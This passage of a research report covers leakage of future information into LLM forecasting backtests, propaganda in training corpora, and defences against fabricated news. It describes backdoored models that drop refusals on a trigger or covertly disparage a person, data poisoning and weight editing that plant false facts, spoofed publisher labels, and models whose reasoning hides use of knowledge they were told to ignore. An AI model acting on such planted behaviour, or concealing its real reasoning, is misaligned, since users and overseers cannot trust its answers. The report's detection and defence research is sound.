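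### Cutoff dates and instructions to forget

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that later information may be missing, not as a guarantee for forecasting tests. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while the developer keeps collecting user feedback for later training. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally denied any knowledge of later events. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered that President Biden had met Xi Jinping in San Francisco on 15 November. In October, the press had discussed a possible meeting, so the model may have guessed the date. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer doesn't change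 the weights afterwards or add later news to the system prompt.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether a prompt can make a model ignore what it learned after a given date, using nine models and about 470 questions from Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared scores on questions that had resolved before all the models' cutoffs with scores on questions that resolved after them. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Knowledge of heavily reported events is probably harder to suppress, which is a problem for anyone testing a system for intelligence work.

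Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem, because about 98% of the explanations they wrote when prompted to reason step by step didn't mention later events. The two groups contained different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the remaining gap. But on the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training didn't, scored 0.204. On later questions, the two models scored about equally.

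### Search results from after the forecast date

A backtest of a system that reads the news also has to keep later articles out of its search results. Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to do this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (February 2026). For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before the question opened and collected around 100 pages. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about the outcome.

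About a third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer. At least one page stated the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Many of these pages were old ones that their owners had kept updating. For a question opened in November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages showed the wrong date, such as one that gave 2020 as the date of its last update but reported Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. Pages can also reveal an answer by what they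 omit. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war revealed that there had been none by 2024.

Older questions had more leaks because their pages had more time to change. Later information appeared in about 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, and in 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, different groups of the Google pages:

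| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak clues up to the full answer | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Strong clues up to the full answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Full answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The abstract gives the best of these scores as 0.10, compared with 0.24 with clean pages. The experiment used 93 questions from 2025 for which the search had found the answer, so it measures how much a leak improves scores when one occurs, not how much the average backtest gains. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. Human graders gave exactly the same grade as the model on 76% of the pages they checked.

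The clean pages didn't improve the forecasts, which casts some doubt on older studies that filtered articles by date and attributed large gains to search.

The order of search results can direct a forecaster's attention to what will later matter, even when every page with future information has been removed. This happens because the software that ranks old pages has learned from more recent events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic.

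### Copied forecasts and questions that reveal their answers

A system can also score well by copying human forecasts. Users of the prediction platform Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model that learned those forecasts in training, or found them in a search, could repeat them. This uses no information from the future, and a user who just wants a good forecast may not mind. But a claim that the model matches the human crowd becomes circular, as with the market prices on ForecastBench. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

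The choice of questions can give away answers too. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that this kind of deduction was possible for at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset and at least 10% of those in another.

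Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related flaw, because the question itself can suggest the answer. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened.

### What models remember about the economy

Economics offers some of the clearest evidence that models memorize data, because agencies publish exact figures for exact dates. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past American statistics without giving it any data. Its answers for the unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its training cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it. For quarterly economic growth, the average error rose from 0.15 points to 0.95.

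They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters after, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after the model's actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though the data covered just five or so quarters.

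Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a model's answers about a period it trained on can't show how well it would have forecast that period. A right answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or an imitation of a forecaster of the time. Removing identifying details doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers removed company names, places, numbers and dates from transcripts of earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls.

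The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. A reader in 2007 might have called an article about the housing market optimistic, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may call it negative. An analyst who asks a model to list the risks in an old report may get the ones that later came true.

A language model can also mix early data with later revisions in its memory, which a backtest would not reveal. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of growth and then revise it, sometimes for years, so a forecaster at the time has only the first estimate. In *Total Recall?*, a study in the Federal Reserve's discussion series, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimates. Its answers resembled a blend of roughly two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure.

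They also asked, for each day over 60 weeks, which month's figures were the latest available for 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named figures that nobody had published yet. Answers named outdated figures even more often. Memory can therefore make a simulated forecaster both too well informed and less accurate, and the two effects may partly cancel out in its score.

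How much future information inflates forecasting scores varies by task. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether American growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which random guessing would do half the time. Some models that had not seen most of the outcomes still scored up to 64%, because they associated certain periods with growth. Such models are therefore a fairer baseline than chance. Six of seven modern models did better than a reader limited to text from before each outcome, so they seem to remember some of the outcomes.

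When Arunkumar and colleagues used language models to read central bank documents for a growth forecast, the models' memory changed the forecast error by only a few percent, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 9% or more. For stock returns, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, judged the advantage from future information to be modest. However, *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that models trained on later text predicted returns better.

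### Fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later information. The test gives a model the same economic figures twice and changes the date:

1. One prompt says that today is 15 May 2005 and gives the interest rate, growth and inflation of the time. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for the interest rate a year ahead.
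2. The other prompt has the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but says that today is 15 February 2030.
3. The researchers run each prompt 100 times and compare the two sets of forecasts.

A model that obeyed the limit would use only the supplied figures for either date, so the two sets of forecasts should match. Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, repeated this test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed it in forecasting each of interest rates, inflation and growth.

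The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When given the November 2008 figures with the real date, the models usually interpreted them as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. When the date was changed to 2030, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date seemed reasonable on their own but suspicious when compared with those for 2030.

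A model can fail the test without having used the outcome. The instruction set the limit three years before the forecast date, so a model that mentions the interest rate cuts of early 2008 in a November 2008 forecast has broken it, even though a forecaster at the time would have known about the cuts. The researchers read a sample of answers and found only a few direct references to anything after the forecast date. A model might also fail because it reacts to the date itself. Qwen's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, though this explained only part of the difference. A model could also pass despite using later information, if it used that information in the same way for both dates.

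### What each remedy costs and misses

The cleanest solution is a live benchmark such as ForecastBench, which uses only questions about future events. But a question about next spring can't be scored until then, and scores from different periods are hard to compare because the questions differ. Researchers can avoid the wait by using questions that resolved after the model's cutoff. There are fewest of these for the newest models, and a comparison of several models can use only questions that resolved after the latest cutoff among them. With this method, any search the models use must also be kept from returning the answers.

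An archive that dates each page by when a crawler saved it can provide that protection. A page saved on 1 June can't contain news from July, whatever date is printed on it. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. Its developers made this choice after finding faults in the date filter of a commercial search service. The drawback is that a system can find only what the crawler saved.

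*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to keep the wider web available while a language model removes pages containing later information. But this filter is given the answer to each question, so it may discard a genuine early forecast because the forecast came true. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that it did this with a prediction about award nominations. Their own system combines 20.1 million saved news pages with live search, and its reviewer is given neither the question nor the answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 web pages. The team rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully and found 14 that had passed despite revealing later information.

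With this screening, search still improved the scores of all eight models that could use it, so reading news does help, even if leaks exaggerated the benefit in earlier tests. But screening cannot remove an answer from a model's weights, so Wang and colleagues set their forecast date at 1 July 2026, after the models' pretraining cutoffs. They will need new questions once developers train models on later text.

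Developers can also keep later text out of a model's weights by training it only on text from before a certain date. *DatedGPT* presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and the ChronoGPT family's cutoffs go back to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of later events for testing. These models have only 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that restricting the training text reduces their performance. A good score for one of them is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model. They are more useful as a comparison that shows how well a forecaster can do without remembering the answer.

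A sound backtest needs several of these protections at once, and its questions should be ones that would have been settled by the time of the test whatever the answer. It should also cover more than one period. Many questions about American politics in 2025, for example, depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. In a test of forecasts made in September 2024, a system that simply assumed the right winner would beat one that gave honest probabilities. It would be less likely to be that lucky again in a second period with a different decisive event.

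None of these methods removes false reports that appeared before the forecast date. A fabricated story from June belongs in an archive of what people could read in June, and the models that Zhang and Stadie tested could not tell such stories from genuine news. Screening the live web can also hide the harm that false reports do. If a newspaper publishes a false report and later corrects it on the same page, a filter will discard the page because the correction is too recent, although a forecaster at the time would have read the uncorrected version and might have believed it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this makes systems look more accurate than they would have been. An archive that saved the uncorrected page gives a fairer test of how a system handles false news.

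## Finding and removing contaminated sources before and after training

Developers can't tell from a report's date whether it is false, so to keep false reports out of a model they have to recognise them by their source, style or claims. Doing this before training takes far less computing than doing it afterwards, when the training may have to be repeated. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that training their model, which has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages, took about 1.5 million processor-hours. The model's developers, at the Latvian language technology company Tilde, also filtered its training corpus specifically for Russian state propaganda, which they believe nobody had done before.

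### Recording where text came from

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published the guidance *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance warns that nobody can assume web-scale datasets are "clean, accurate, and free of malicious content". The agencies want developers to record where each text came from and what has happened to it since (its provenance) in a signed log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. They say companies that supply datasets or models should certify that these contain no data known to be compromised.

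Hashes would stop the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, provided that the dataset's publisher had stored them, because the new page's hash wouldn't match the one on file. But a hash can't help with a page that was false when it went online. The guidance acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and how they edited it. Such a record helps establish that a file is authentic, but the content can still be untrue.

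Provenance records are most useful when a developer later learns that a group of sites is fake and needs to find which documents came from them.

European rules have since pushed developers towards some of the same tools, this time to protect copyright. Bergmanis and colleagues explain that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should avoid known piracy sites and prevent their models from reproducing copyrighted text. Tilde responded with web-address filters, deduplication and a test for memorised passages, all of which are also relevant to propaganda.

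### Blocklists and reliability ratings

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes everything published at the listed web addresses without anyone having to read it. Tilde blocked the domains that the EU has sanctioned, including the Pravda network, and those that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. It describes this as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. It also checked the 300 most frequent domains in each language for other sites to exclude.

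Blocklists miss any site that nobody has listed. In *The LLM data dilemma*, Bergmanis describes many pro-Russian Serbian outlets that no EU ban covers. One had used fake images to illustrate a story about NATO convoys flooding Polish roads. Tilde kept its own list as well as the public ones, but its developers still had to judge many sites case by case.

A bigger gap is that blocklists miss text copied to other sites. Blocking known government and news websites would have left 88% of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found in a Chinese corpus. Blocklists also miss text that an outsider plants on a respectable site. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation, describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in a page's HTML. A crawler could copy the article, but a person checking the site by eye would miss it.

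Ratings let a developer do more than keep or drop a site, but they apply to whole outlets rather than individual articles. A developer who excluded every outlet that State Media Monitor now rates as controlled would also lose accurate reporting from Al Jazeera and the Voice of America.

Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* that developers use ratings as weights instead. Authoritative sources would count for more on sensitive subjects. Developers could keep a widespread scam in the corpus with some context but remove most of the repetitions. They also propose flagging topics discussed heavily but mostly by obscure sites, which is a reasonable way to look for data voids. The paper gives no test results for these proposals.

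### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers mostly measure style, so they may not catch the false content that a blocklist misses. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports a test of a rebuilt version of the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and selected web pages from random pages in Common Crawl. Its scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets with a poor record.

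The filter scored some subjects much higher than others. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after the researchers allowed for length and a few other features. Such a filter would tend to keep political writing, where one would expect to find most propaganda.

Newer classifiers learn from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is, usually on a scale from 0 to 5. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three of them on 100,000 web pages, before and after a language model rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia with instructions to keep the information the same. Rewriting raised the average score from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7%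 of the pages that had originally scored 2 or less now passed. That is a small share, but rewriting costs little, and a network that already translates its articles by machine could easily rewrite them too.

Part of the problem is the ratings used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 pages by the same criteria as the language model, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked pages where rewriting made the most difference, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

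There is some evidence that quality filtering favours propaganda. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, counted documents from the Pravda network in an Nvidia corpus sorted by quality. They made up 2 documents per million in the low-quality part and 30 per million, or about 22,000 documents, in the high-quality part. The count comes from a personal blog and lacks the same figures for ordinary news, which the classifier may favour just as much. Still, if the filter were at all sensitive to truth, the network's rate should have been lower in the high-quality part.

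Quality filters can also rate the same text differently. *AboutMe* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.38 between the scores of two filters trained on Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a measure of how predictable the text was.

### Deduplication

Deduplication doesn't check whether pages are true either, but it can do more against propaganda than a quality score because most of these networks rely on repetition. In the collapsed dam example, a network's 1,700 pages raised the probability of the false answer from 10% to 67%. If those pages are all copies of one article and deduplication keeps only one, the corpus has 101 false pages and 900 true ones, and the probability falls back to 10%. If the network instead uses a language model to write every page from scratch, deduplication leaves all 1,700 in the corpus.

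Tilde's deduplication software catches lightly edited copies of an article but misses thorough paraphrases. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared in the data, and drops a document when more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. For most languages, Tilde ran the software on the whole dataset of that language, so a story published in twelve languages could remain once in each. The English data was too large for the software, so Tilde relied on whatever deduplication the original datasets' creators had done.

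Tilde then put some repetition back to make up for the shortage of text in small languages, training the model on their documents up to about two and a half times (2.35 for Latvian and 2.17 for Serbian). The developers stayed below three because earlier research suggested that memorisation becomes a risk at three or four repetitions. This is a sensible way to help small languages, but a pro-Russian Serbian article that passed the filters would have appeared about twice in training.

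### Checking the claims themselves

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of medical uses, calls comprehensive screening of training data by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) attempts automated screening with a rater, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, that gives each document a separate score for factual accuracy. The rater scored 322 million documents in pieces of 512 tokens and averaged their scores for each document. The developers then kept only documents above the median for accuracy and for two measures of teaching quality.

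This is closer to what is needed than a style score, but it has three problems. Averaging means that a single false paragraph has little effect on the score of a long, accurate article. A median cut-off removes half of the documents on that measure, however many falsehoods the corpus contains. The rater can only compare a claim with what it learned in its own training, and the much stronger models in Zhang and Stadie's test on recent news failed because of the same limit.

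Alber and colleagues check a finished model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check leaves the training corpus and the model unchanged. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced. It runs in close to real time on ordinary hardware and works with any model.

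That 91.9% is the recall, the share of harmful content that the check finds. NYU Langone doesn't give the precision, the share of flagged content that is harmful, and the two can be very different when harmful answers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the check flags 92 of them but also 5% of the sound answers. It then wrongly flags 495 answers, so only 92 of the 587 flagged answers are harmful, a precision of 16%. The 5% is invented, and anyone running such a check on billions of web pages would need the real figure.

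The approach also needs a reference that is complete and changes slowly. Medical knowledge comes close to that, but information about a war is incomplete and changes quickly. For example, a knowledge graph that still listed Bashar al-Assad as Syria's president would have flagged the first true reports of his fall.

### How Tilde filtered Russian text

After applying its blocklists, Tilde still found a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in its Russian data. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore also filtered the data by topic. They sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

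The topic filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents, or roughly 4 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. The corpus still had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, more than of any other human language except English, French, German and Polish. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 1.0% of Russian pages in a different web corpus, but they identified those pages by web address. The topic filter probably caught a lot of copied and imitated material that an address filter would have missed.

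The topic filter also deleted sound material. It sorts documents by subject, regardless of their claims, so it would remove an exiled newspaper's investigation of the war along with the official version. A slanted report about grain prices or vaccines could stay in. The filter covered only Russian-language text, so the Serbian outlets that worried Bergmanis would have been removed only if they were on a blocklist.

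Nobody has measured how the filter affected the model's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues hadn't tested the model for bias or safety, and training a second version without the filter was too expensive. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. They also point out that most of the model's languages lack the usual bias benchmarks, and that a machine translation of an American test about American stereotypes would reveal little about bias in Latvian.

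The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a suitable test, a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language that put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to sixty models in three languages. Some questions were neutral, some biased and some manipulative. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. A ranking like this can't isolate the effect of a filter, because the models differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them to answer. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on data that differed only in the filtered text. This needn't take 1.5 million hours, because the developer could continue training an existing model, as Waight and colleagues did to measure the effect of Chinese state news.

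### Whose viewpoint the filter removes

Bergmanis and colleagues defend deleting Russian writing about history and war against the objection that this imposes a viewpoint. They argue that the Russian state has already imposed one. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and the authorities have also restricted what people may publish about LGBT subjects. Russian text on these subjects is therefore one-sided because of what the law allows, and it doesn't show the balance of opinion among Russian speakers. The developers argue that the corpus's text in other languages comes from places where people can publish competing views.

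The argument is strong for text published inside Russia, but it doesn't justify deleting what Russian speakers publish abroad, where those laws have much less force. It is also weaker for some of the other languages, given Bergmanis's own findings in Serbian. The developers partly rely on NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, which gave a far higher figure than the Harvard one. They concede that strict filtering may have reduced the model's knowledge of Russian society, including the kind found in discussion forums.

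An unfiltered corpus isn't neutral either. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three families of open models for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and up to 6.3 times as common in the fine-tuning data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own stances (0.88). The correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the stances, and a political leaning isn't a falsehood, but the result suggests that removing nothing is also a choice. Ferentinos and colleagues advise caution with any intervention in political speech, and suggest reserving it for cases such as foreign governments trying to manipulate what models say about elections.

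For small languages, the objection is more practical. Blocking controlled outlets would remove at least a tenth of the Uyghur text in Li and colleagues' corpus, by their figures. Bergmanis found that a quarter of the 300 most frequent domains in one Latvian dataset were large machine-translated sites. Removing them would probably improve the model's Latvian and might also remove some machine-translated propaganda, but would shrink an already small corpus.

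Quality filters also remove text, but they receive less public debate. In the experiment with the GPT-3 filter, school newspaper articles from wealthy, urban and well-educated areas scored higher than those from poorer and rural areas.

### Labelling sources instead of removing them

A developer could also keep doubtful text and begin each document with a label naming its source, in the hope that the model learns which sources are reliable. In the dam example, the network's 1,700 pages would carry its name and the other 1,000 pages would carry their publishers' names. The model could then learn to predict "neglect" after the network's name, and "shelling" nine times out of ten after the others. It would still be able to describe the propaganda's claims, which is useful to an analyst who studies propaganda.

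A user's question has no publisher label, so the model could fall back on the overall mixture of training text, in which the false cause has a probability of two thirds. A developer might avoid this by placing a trusted source's label before every question, but that works only if the model has learned to associate the label with the facts. Copied text can also have the wrong label, since a state article republished on a biotech company's website would carry the company's name.

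In the experiments described earlier, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to favour reliable-looking sources, while those of Slocum and of Mayne suggest that models learn little from cited institutions or warnings. But Slocum's synthetic documents all supported the false claim, so the model was given no examples of a reliable source contradicting an unreliable one, which are what would teach it to tell the two apart.

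### Looking for contamination in a finished model

Outsiders, and developers who have taken over someone else's model, may not have access to the training data. Their usual first test is text completion, which DFRLab tried on Llama.

A negative result on this test is weak evidence that a model did not train on a document, as Tilde's version shows. Bergmanis and colleagues took 965 documents from the last part of the training data, gave the model the first half of each and compared its continuation with the second half. Only 51 continuations were similar enough to examine further. Of these, 42 were translations, computer code or mathematics, where a good guess often resembles the original. One real case of repetition was an Estonian medical text that appeared at least five times in the data. The model had trained on all 965 documents, so the test failed to flag about 95% of them.

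If the training corpus is available, a developer can search it for the wording of a suspicious answer. This finds copied passages, but models often change the details. For example, one of Tian and Rizoiu's models wrote "13 people were arrested for arson", and a search for that phrase would not have found the bushfire posts it came from.

Other tests look for poisoned behaviour directly. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with hidden behaviours, using six existing models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some stopped refusing harmful requests when given a trigger, some labelled dangerous prompts as safe, and others responded in a hostile tone. The tester in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data, a clean copy of the model or the trigger.

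The crudest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added around 24,000 random tokens to prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to search for a trigger, never found it. They found generic strings that caused bad behaviour whether or not anyone had poisoned the model.

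The figure of 14 out of 28 is generous because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have to either assume it was a single token or try a vast number of phrases. False alarms were also common. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not useful evidence. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false alarms by also measuring how each token affects the link between the model's weights and the behaviour.

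One attack in the benchmark is much closer to ordinary propaganda than the others. The researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no trigger phrase. The attack worked in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest in the benchmark because searching for tokens won't reveal it to anyone who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target. A false belief about a dam or a massacre is even harder to find this way, since the model's tone may not change.

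The poisoning was visible mainly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the models' scores moved by up to 10 points while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. But the researchers measured this shift against clean models trained in the same way, and a tester in the situation they describe wouldn't have one. Poisoned examples also made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues' trigger needed in pretraining.

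For a forecasting team, asking a model about specific claims is therefore more useful than searching for triggers. This method only works for claims that someone has thought of. The questions should cover both the claim and the decisions and estimates that depend on it.

### What repair can do

Further training on accurate text is the most dependable repair, but how well it works depends on what else the model has learned. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, this training restored correct answers to direct questions, but the models' decisions recovered only if true statements had remained in the training data alongside the false ones.

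Pruning deletes parts of the network, on the assumption that a planted behaviour occupies a small area of it. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%. But the models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In models trained to use a hostile tone, pruning damaged the model as much as it weakened the attack. After the researchers removed 90% of the network, these models did no better than guessing on knowledge questions, and their hostility increased.

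Editing changes a small number of a model's weights to replace a single fact. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how an attacker could use this method. In a test on 1,025 facts, the researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other medical tasks. The same method could presumably replace a false fact with a true one, which would suit an isolated error such as a wrong date. But a narrative that a network has repeated in thousands of articles consists of many connected claims, and a developer would have to identify and edit each of them.

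Unlearning trains a model to make unwanted text less likely, which isn't the same as teaching it the truth. Suppose a poisoned model gives Marseille a probability of 0.40 as the capital of France and Paris 0.10, and unlearning lowers Marseille to 0.02 but leaves Paris at 0.10. The difference in log-likelihood, the measure of belief described earlier, rises from −1.39 to +1.61, so the model passes the test. Yet it still gives Paris only a one in ten chance, and the probability taken from Marseille has gone to other wrong answers. A developer who uses unlearning should check that the right answer has become more likely, and also train the model on accurate text about the same subject.

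The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without the bad source. This doesn't always require starting over, because developers usually save copies of a model during training. If they also recorded when each document was used, they can return to the last copy saved before the bad text appeared, remove the text from the data, and continue from there. If the text first appeared in the last quarter of TildeOpen's training, this would take around 375,000 processor-hours instead of 1.5 million.

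## Protecting a forecaster that reads the open web

Retraining a model doesn't protect it from false articles that are published later and turn up in its searches. Telling the model to be careful doesn't help much either. In their stock experiments, Zhang and Stadie told the model to weigh the evidence critically because it might be unreliable, yet one fabricated article still reversed most forecasts that opposed it. Lu and Zhang told their calibrated forecaster to distrust single-source reports and to move far from the base rate only for "concrete, confirmed developments". But a fabricated article can easily describe concrete developments and call them confirmed, and the calibrated forecaster followed false articles as often as the standard version did.

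Both teams therefore tested defences that change what the model reads or how the system combines its forecasts. Each defence also affects forecasts on days without an attack, which will be nearly every day for most operators.

### Removing suspicious passages

Passage filtering adds a step between the search and the forecast. The system gives the model each retrieved passage separately, along with today's date, and prompts it to classify the passage as fabricated or not. It deletes any passage classified as fabricated, and the model forecasts from the rest. Microsoft and NVIDIA sell tools that use a similar method to screen retrieved text for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie adapted the method to fabricated news.

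The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut reversals on stock questions from 74% to 23%. That is almost complete protection, because about 20% of opposing forecasts reverse by chance even without a fabricated article. But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers added to test the response to fresh news, because a model can't check events after its knowledge cutoff. The choice of model matters a great deal, since GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 20% of genuine passages as fabricated and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68%.

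With no attack under way, the filter changed 27% of decisions (up, down or too small to act on). Running the unprotected system a second time changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about nine percentage points. It mostly made forecasts smaller. Of those that had been large enough to act on, only 37% were still large enough and in the same direction. Accuracy didn't fall measurably, but the stock forecasts were little better than chance even without the filter, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

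The filter relies on false stories being entirely invented. It removed only 35% of genuine articles in which the researchers had changed one fact, and those articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. This weakness matters even without a deliberate attack, because much ordinary misinformation is a true story with a wrong detail, like the claim about arson arrests in Australia. Still, 32% is less than half the rate for wholly invented articles, so a filter reduces the threat to an operator.

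Lu and Zhang tried a filter that needs less computation and detects machine-written text by its perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 3 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among three equally likely ones. Their fabricated articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for real news. A cut-off that discarded 5% of the real articles removed every fabricated one, or 92% of them when a different model computed the perplexity.

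This defence depends on machine-written text being unusually predictable. When the fabricated articles were less predictable, the filter caught 31% of them, and the rest still flipped 67% of eligible forecasts. Language models that write better may already have made the method obsolete. Zhang and Stadie ran a related detector on 230 articles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for their prediction-market questions, and 226 of them fell within the normal range for genuine news. Whether a machine wrote an article is also a poor guide to whether it is true, since people can write hoaxes and a press office can use a language model to draft an accurate statement.

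### Checking the publisher

An allow-list admits articles only from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their archive. False articles from obscure sites then flipped 14% of eligible forecasts, down from 74%, and random variation produces about 14% anyway. Without an attack, the Brier score barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248.

The list of approved outlets fails if the publisher labels are false. When the same false articles carried the names of approved outlets, they flipped 77% of forecasts. In this archive, the label was a field in a data file that nobody had verified. A system that fetches pages itself can record the web domain each page came from, which is much harder to fake. This check isn't available for text that arrives through an aggregator or a syndicated feed.

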